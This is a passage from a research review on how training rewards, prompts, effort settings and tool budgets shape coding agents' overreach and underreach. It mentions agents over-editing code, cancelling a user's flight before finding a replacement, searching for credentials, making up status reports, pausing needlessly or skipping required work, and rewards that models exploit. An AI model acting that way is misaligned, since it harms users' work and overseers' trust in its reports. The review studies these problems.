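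So one model can learn to be bolder or more cautious on request, instead of having one level of caution fixed by training. However, its average accuracy fell short of the 90% target, and the experiment tested it on questions with checkable answers, not agent tasks.

### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one tendency can also cause a problem other than the opposite tendency. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where reducing one bias in a reward pushes the model toward exploiting another feature correlated with it.

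They trained a 3B Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

$$r = \text{reward model score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They used penalty strengths of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
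| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

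Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as training pressure moving from length to confidence. Penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor answers that sound sure. But a model with less room to qualify its answers might sound more certain even if the reward model had no such preference. The experiment is stronger evidence for the side effects than for their explanation.

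They also retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models and found that it could leave a bias in either direction. When they pooled answers to many general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models tested favored longer answers. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so a model trained with it would learn from these remaining biases, which the pooled figure does not show.

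Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far, because that depends on what the model writes after training with the corrected reward. Of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed, none reported enough evidence to rule out the two bad outcomes. They recommend training with the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among a model's responses, and then measuring features that the correction didn't target.

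All of this work concerns chat models that give a single reply, so it suggests a risk for agents but does not measure the effect in them. If a developer penalizes large edits and then checks only edit size, they can't distinguish an agent that has stopped making unneeded changes from one that has stopped doing part of the job.

### Why a small change can be the wrong one

Suppose a program's file import tool and billing page both use the date parser. A user asks the agent to support dates with slashes. The agent could change the shared parser, which would affect both parts, or add a special case to the import tool.

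| What the project's documents establish | Right response | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Only imported files use slashes | Change the import tool | Changing the parser also alters billing |
| All dates may use slashes | Change the parser | A special case leaves billing unfinished |
| Neither | Ask | The agent guesses at a decision that belongs to someone else |

Each change might take three lines, and both would pass the existing tests if no test includes a date with slashes. If all dates may use slashes, the special case is underreach, even though the patch is small and tidy. A penalty on edit size would further encourage this underreach if the special case were a line shorter. The Rust-editing model that failed to rename an identifier throughout a function made a similar mistake, since the correct edit was the larger one.

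A small action can also have the wrong target, as when a short command deletes the wrong branch of a project. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded separately whether an agent did what the user intended, acted on the wrong target or went beyond the necessary scope. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 software operations tasks, varying how clearly the request stated the action, the target and the possible damage. In five combinations of model and agent software, the agent acted on a wrong target, exceeded the scope or did both in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents that acted more often appeared to succeed more often, but they also made more of these errors.

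Real requests often need large changes as well. In Cursor's internal benchmark, built from its engineers' sessions, the median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks of bug fixes. Cursor's requests are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 or more. An agent that learned from single-line bugs to keep its edits small could leave many of these tasks unfinished.

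### What a two-sided reward would need

A reward that discourages both overreach and underreach would need at least four things:

- **A penalty for unrequested changes.** It should depend on what the request covers rather than on the number of lines.
- **A penalty for missing work.** The scorer needs to check each requirement, including any that an easy test would miss.
- **A fair value for questions.** The user replies, and the score depends on the work that follows, minus a small charge.
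- **Varied tasks.** Training should include tasks where a wide change is right, others where a small one is, and others where the agent should change nothing.

The penalties also have to be in proportion to the harm. Suppose meeting a task's last requirement adds 0.25 to the reward, while an unrequested side effect subtracts 1. The agent does better by skipping the requirement whenever attempting it has more than a 25% chance of causing a side effect. Skipping it may be sensible if the side effect is lost data, but not if it is a stray comment.

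The mix of training tasks determines how much an agent gains by learning which ones need a change. An agent that always edits has little to gain if 90% of tasks need a change, because it is already right 90% of the time, but it has more to gain if only half do. An even mix could make the agent too passive in ordinary use, though, where most requests probably need a change. Zhan and colleagues' models learned considerable restraint when only about one program in six was already correct, so an even split may not be necessary.

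*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build tasks that don't reward a habit of always acting or always refusing. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, set in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Scores were largely independent of the models' general ability to solve tasks.

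The benchmark also shows why a scorer has to look at an agent's actions as well as its final message. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, some agents canceled first, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem, leaving the user without a flight. A judge who read only the final message might have given them credit for stopping.

In FixedBench, telling agents that they could leave the code alone made both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini more likely to leave broken code unchanged, but only when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. The instruction didn't reduce their success on untouched bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 72.0% to 72.5% and GPT-5.4 mini from 60.8% to 65.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the training, but a reward that values restraint could cause the same failure if every training task were either untouched or completely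 finished.

### Training that scores both sides

Some training methods already have parts of such a reward. The closest reward for asking questions may be the one Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to train a 32B model on coding and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements, that the agent mostly discovers as it works. A question about one of these gaps adds 0.3 to the reward, while an irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives a reward equal to the share of the gaps it found.

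After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and completed more held-out tasks, although it was not directly rewarded for completing tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

This reward favors asking questions. Even without the final bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Every task was also missing information that the model could get only by asking, so the results don't show whether it would refrain from asking when a request was complete. The reward doesn't measure unrequested edits either.

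Methods that score edits have different omissions:

| Training reward | Unrequested changes | Missing work | Questions | Tasks where no change is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseCoder | Penalized | Penalized | Not possible | None |
| Tests, with correct programs added | Penalized only on correct programs | Penalized if tests catch it | Not possible | About one in six |
| HiL-Bench | Not scored | Only gaps the agent didn't find | Rewarded or penalized | None |

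No published training run appears to combine all four parts, so it isn't known how well they would work together. Cursor does measure both tendencies in Composer 2. One of its tests covers ambiguous prompts, and another covers questions that the agent should answer without editing code. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, but it doesn't publish how it weights its rewards.

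## How far can prompts, effort settings and tool budgets change an agent's eagerness?

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change how much it does by rewording the prompt, choosing an effort setting or limiting its tool calls. The evidence is best for prompts. Adding one clause to the prompt cut frontier models' unnecessary edits by about a third when they fixed small bugs. Effort settings change how much an agent reasons and works, but they don't reliably change how much code it edits. Tool budgets can stop an agent from doing too much, but too tight a budget can leave the task unfinished.

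### One added clause

Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python functions, averaging about 10 lines each, from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests. They planted one or two small bugs in each function, so they knew the smallest fix.

One study tested 50 configurations of frontier models, some with extended reasoning, on two versions of a prompt. The plain version ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and was otherwise identical.

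The clause lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, and excess distance fell in all 50 configurations. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%, with gains in 40 configurations. Smaller edits are less likely to break something, which may explain the gain. But DeepSeek R1's pass rate fell from 82.0% to 78.2%.

The clause tended to help most with the models that over-edited most. With high reasoning, it reduced GPT-5.5's excess editing from 0.299 to 0.159, but Claude Opus 4.7's only from 0.075 to 0.059. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it, so choosing a different model could matter more than adding the clause.

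Zhu and colleagues think that models over-edit because they act as if the user had asked for robust code. GPT-5.5 labeled working repairs that had very large excess edits. Of these, 63.2% solved the task again instead of patching the code locally, and 34.7% changed outputs or side effects. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logged processor use with one record per line. Its version wrote a single JSON array instead, which passed the tests but could break programs that read the log.

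The plain request may have encouraged some of the over-editing, because asking a model to "complete" a function suggests that something is missing. A request only to "fix this bug" might have produced less over-editing and left less for the clause to correct.

Stronger wording had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, the one model on which the researchers compared several instructions:

| Instruction | Pass rate | Excess distance |
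|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit appeared to do almost no harm in this test, where no bug needed a change to more than two lines. On larger tasks, such as those in Cursor's internal benchmark, the same instruction would often force an agent to leave work unfinished.

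### When a prompt for small edits costs working repairs

Ke and colleagues tested a similar instruction, "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." They counted how often each model produced a correct fix no larger than the reference repair.

| Model and language | Pass rate | Correct minimal fixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 84.5% → 86.9% | 52.2% → 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 90.7% → 92.2% | 44.9% → 63.8% |
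| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Python | 86.3% → 87.2% | 60.7% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Python | 53.8% → 50.9% | 33.7% → 32.1% |
| GPT-4, Verilog | 69.5% → 56.0% | 2.3% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Verilog | 56.7% → 68.0% | 19.1% → 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 57.1% | 36.7% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 44.5% | 34.1% → 34.2% |

The instruction helped the two commercial models most and didn't help the 3B model. On Verilog, GPT-4 almost never made a minimal fix without the instruction. With it, GPT-4 made many more, but its pass rate dropped by 13.5 points. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 had been rewriting circuits whose bugs it couldn't find, and the instruction discouraged this. Gemini's pass rate on the same problems rose by 11.4 points, so the instruction's effect on pass rate depends on the model as well as the language.

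### Do these prompts work on whole projects?

Luo and colleagues are more pessimistic about repository repair, concluding that prompts asking for small changes can hardly reduce patch size. They compared patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, grouping the systems by whether their prompts did so explicitly, implicitly or not at all. On average, systems with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than the projects' developers, and systems with no instruction changed 191% more. Systems with only implicit guidance had the smallest patches, at 50% more.

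This comparison can't show what the instruction does, because the systems also differ in their models and workflows. Luo and colleagues describe their analysis as showing association, not causation. Some builders may have added the instruction because their system was producing bloated patches. Luo and colleagues kept five versions of one system, SWE-agent, to compare models, and those versions produced patches that ranged from 276% to 4,462% larger than the developers'. Differences this large between models could easily hide the effect of a sentence in the prompt.

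The two studies also count different things. Zhu and colleagues measured changes inside one function, where an instruction to keep the original code clearly applies. Luo and colleagues counted whole patches, which can include new test files and scripts for reproducing the bug. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, most of the extra edits on the same benchmark were tests. An agent could therefore keep all of the original code, as instructed, and still produce a large patch by adding test files.

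Luo and colleagues have more direct evidence that prompts can shrink repository patches. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make patches from four systems more concise, and those from OpenHands went from 127% larger than the developers' patches to 8% larger. But the shortened OpenHands patches resolved 29 fewer of the 500 issues, and those from the other three systems resolved 30 to 44 fewer. Claude was editing finished patches, so the result doesn't show how an agent would respond to the same instruction while it was still working and could run tests.

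Prompts have also changed how the same agent behaves in real repositories. Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling agents they could leave the code alone made them much less likely to edit it when the issue was already fixed. Stating what the user had authorized reduced out-of-scope actions.

Researchers could measure how a preservation instruction affects patch size by running one agent on the same issues with and without the instruction, and counting code separately from tests. The Microsoft researchers wrote intervention prompts for their study but didn't run them.

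### How developers' advice has changed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompting guides show which habits the companies expect users to correct. In its coding tips for GPT-5, OpenAI says that the model tries to be thorough when gathering context, and suggests telling it how eager to be. Users can give it a tool budget and say when it should check in. In its sample wording, OpenAI tells the agent to proceed on the most reasonable assumption without asking for confirmation, and to record that assumption for the user.

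Later guidance leaves more to the model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 can often infer how much work the user wants, but that users should still specify which actions need approval and which ambiguities the model should ask about.

GPT-6 Astra has partly the reverse problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to ask questions, and may stop when the user expected it to make an assumption and continue. Astra can also test small changes more than necessary.

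Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making a backup branch, but can also pause for permission it doesn't need. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 can add steps or substitute its own judgment about what the task should be.

The suggested wording mostly works by settling decisions that a short request leaves open. These are paraphrases of the companies' examples:

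| Decision | Wording that lowers initiative | Wording that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want a change? | If the user describes a problem, report findings and stop (Fable 5) | Treat "can you..." as an instruction to do the work (GPT-6) |
| How much should change? | Don't clean up code around a bug fix (Fable 5) | Don't settle for a partial solution (GPT-6) |
| When should the agent ask? | Pause before destructive actions or real changes of scope (Fable 5) | Finish all authorized work before asking (GPT-6) |
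| How much should it check? | Once the required tests pass, test further only for a reason (GPT-6) | Check the work at regular intervals (Fable 5) |

For Opus 5, Anthropic uses one instruction to address both underreach and overreach, telling the model to finish the whole task but avoid actions clearly beyond it. If the request seems mistaken, the model should say so briefly and still do the task as asked.

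### Where prompts fail

A prompt that prevents underreach in one model could waste effort in another. For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic recommends asking for regular checks and using separate agents to verify the work. For Opus 5, it recommends deleting instructions to verify, because the model already checks its work and the extra instructions make it check too much.

Old instructions can also become unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations could miss a change in how much unrequested work the models do if they mostly measure whether the code works.

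A model can also follow an instruction too literally. If a user asks Opus 5 to report only serious problems in a code review, it may leave out real bugs the user would have wanted to know about. Anthropic suggests asking for every problem and filtering the list afterward.

Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to standing rules for agents in project files such as `AGENTS.md`. An unclear or conflicting rule can make it stop early. OpenAI recommends auditing these files and asking the model to quote the rule that made it pause.

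Wording that raises initiative can also encourage overreach. OpenAI thought system prompts emphasizing persistence could make GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized actions more likely. Its sample prompt for GPT-6 again tells the model to persist until the user's goal is complete. The prompt makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible actions, and lists read-only actions among those the agent may take on its own. But searching for a password is read-only, and credential searches are the kind of overreach that became more common with Astra. A developer who uses this prompt should probably add limits on credentials and private data.

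The guides are useful because they come from companies that have seen a lot of their models' behavior, but they rarely include measurements. In one partial exception, Anthropic says, without giving rates, that telling Fable 5 to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports in testing, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

### What an effort setting changes

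An effort setting controls how much a model reasons and works. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, has five levels, from `low` to `max`. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompting guides don't explain how the companies train models to respond to these settings. One way would be to include the setting *s* in the prompt and charge a different price for effort at each level:

$$r = \text{success} - \lambda_s \times \text{effort}$$

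Suppose an agent can handle a bug in three ways. The last three columns give the expected reward at low effort (λ = 0.10), medium effort (λ = 0.03) and high effort (λ = 0.005).

| Approach | Chance of success | Units of effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 70% | 1 | **0.60** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Fix it and run tests | 85% | 3 | 0.55 | **0.76** | 0.84 |
| Fix it, run tests and search for related faults | 90% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.66 | **0.86** |

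The approach that gets the highest reward differs at each level, so one model can learn all three and use the setting to choose between them. Similarly, L1 puts a target length in the prompt, He et al. put a confidence target there, and both reward the model for following the target.

However, GRPO could make the effort levels less distinct. When every attempt at a task succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels λ, so training pushes equally hard toward less effort at every level. He and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence targets.

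At the high setting, the penalty for an extra unit of effort is only 0.005, whether the agent spends it on a useful test or on renaming functions. The setting therefore does little to discourage unrequested work, though it doesn't reward it. That would fit Anthropic's account of Fable 5, in which higher effort often produces the most rigorous checking but can also lead to unrequested refactoring. Anthropic's remedy is a prompt that limits scope.

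### Does more reasoning make edits smaller?

Zhu and colleagues also ran many of their models with and without extended reasoning. This comparison is coarser than one between effort levels, but it shows how reasoning and the preservation clause interact. The table gives the excess distance without reasoning, then with it. For GPT-5, the two values are for minimal and high effort.

| Model | Plain request | With the preservation clause |
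|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.397 → 0.438 | 0.270 → 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 → 0.395 | 0.285 → 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.299 | 0.157 → 0.159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 → 0.060 | 0.049 → 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 → 0.075 | 0.056 → 0.059 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.210 → 0.218 |

Reasoning made Opus 4.6's edits smaller, both under the plain request and when the prompt asked it to preserve the code. It made almost no difference to the size of GPT-5.5's edits. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 made larger edits with reasoning under the plain request, but smaller ones when asked to preserve the code.

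GPT-5.4's pass rate followed the same pattern. With reasoning, it fell from 77.0% to 72.3% under the plain request but rose from 78.2% to 81.0% with the clause. Extra reasoning may help these models pursue whatever goal they infer, whether robust code or a small repair. This is only a hypothesis, since the other models don't show the pattern and each average covers a slightly different set of working repairs.

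Reasoning also didn't reliably keep code simple. Under the plain request, GPT-5.5's working repairs added more branching and nesting with reasoning than without it, though the edits were about the same size.

GPT-5.4 mini's results on already-fixed issues suggest that more effort may not help an agent recognize when no change is needed. For Opus 5, Anthropic says that lower effort reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten replies, so users who want a brief answer should ask for one.

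The highest effort setting often isn't necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to try low and medium effort again before choosing a higher level, because the model reasons more efficiently than GPT-5.4. Anthropic says Fable 5 at lower settings often outperforms earlier Claude models at `xhigh`. With GPT-6, developers can also raise the effort for a difficult step and lower it again for routine follow-ups.

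None of these results measures how much work an agent leaves unfinished at each effort level. A pass rate doesn't distinguish incomplete repairs from wrong ones. Researchers could run one agent at every effort level on tasks with several requirements and record which requirements it misses. If a task involves two date formats, and the agent repairs only numeric dates at low effort but both formats at high effort, the partial repair is underreach. The user may have chosen low effort to save money, but probably expected a less careful repair of both formats rather than a repair of only one.

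### What a tool budget can limit

A tool budget can be an instruction in the prompt, a counter the agent sees, or a cap the software enforces. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 includes budgets written into the prompt. Opus 5 hands work to other agents more readily than earlier Claude models. For this model, Anthropic describes enforced caps on how many of these agents can run at once, how many levels deep they can delegate, and how much a run can cost.

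An agent can plan around a cap on tool calls only if it knows about the cap. Suppose a thorough repair takes 12 calls (eight to read files, one to make the fix and three to test it) and succeeds 85% of the time. A shorter version takes eight calls (five to read files, one to make the fix and two to test it) and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Cap on tool calls | Agent that doesn't know the cap | Agent that plans for it |
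|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 60% |
| 12 | 85% | 85% |
| 50 | 85% | 85% |

With a cap of eight tool calls, the agent that doesn't know about the cap uses every call to read files and never starts the fix. Raising the cap to 12 solves the problem. Raising it to 50 has no further effect, because the agent ends the run itself after 12 calls.

Researchers could give the same agent the same task with announced budgets of 8 and 50 tool calls, then compare its first few calls to see whether it plans around the budget. An agent that plans would read fewer files from the start when it has only 8 calls, while one that doesn't would begin the same way with either budget and then run out of calls or rush at the end.

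The reactions developers have described look more like hurrying than planning. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up too early near its context limit. That limit was on tokens rather than tool calls, but the model could see it, so showing an agent its budget doesn't guarantee that it will plan well. When training penalized Cursor's model for using more turns, it began making several tool calls at once, which is closer to planning.

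Raising a budget would mainly help an agent that keeps using it up, as Inkling did on the benchmark of patient cases, rather than one that stops on its own.

A tool budget is also a poor defense against overreach, because it limits the number of actions regardless of what they do. An agent can delete a backup file in one call, so even a tight budget allows it. A tight budget might even encourage a risky shortcut if the safe approach takes more calls. Budgets are better for limiting excessive calls, such as repeated searches or unnecessary delegation.

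### Defaults and inabilities

These controls help show whether a model does something by default or because it can't do otherwise. If one sentence in the prompt makes edits smaller and the model still fixes as many bugs, it could already make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues reach this conclusion about over-editing. For Qwen3-14B, the three-line limit removed about 80% of the excess without lowering the pass rate, so most of its over-editing on these small bugs was a default.

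The same reasoning doesn't cover every case. When GPT-4 made smaller fixes to Verilog code, it solved fewer problems, so some of its large edits were probably making up for bugs it couldn't locate. The 3B model barely responded to the instruction, which may mean that it failed to follow the instruction or couldn't find a smaller fix. Any excess editing that remains after a prompt could be a default that the prompt didn't change, an inability to find a smaller fix, or a reasonable alternative repair.

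A prompt's effect also doesn't show which stage of training produced a default behavior. But if a model can already make smaller edits when asked, training only has to make it more likely to do so when nobody asks.

Training can also change a habit more than a prompt does. For the 7B model, Ke and colleagues' instruction raised the rate of correct minimal fixes by about 6 percentage points on Python and 1 on Verilog, while edit-aware training raised it by about 21 points on Python and 31 on Verilog. Users often don't specify scope, which leaves the agent with only its trained default.
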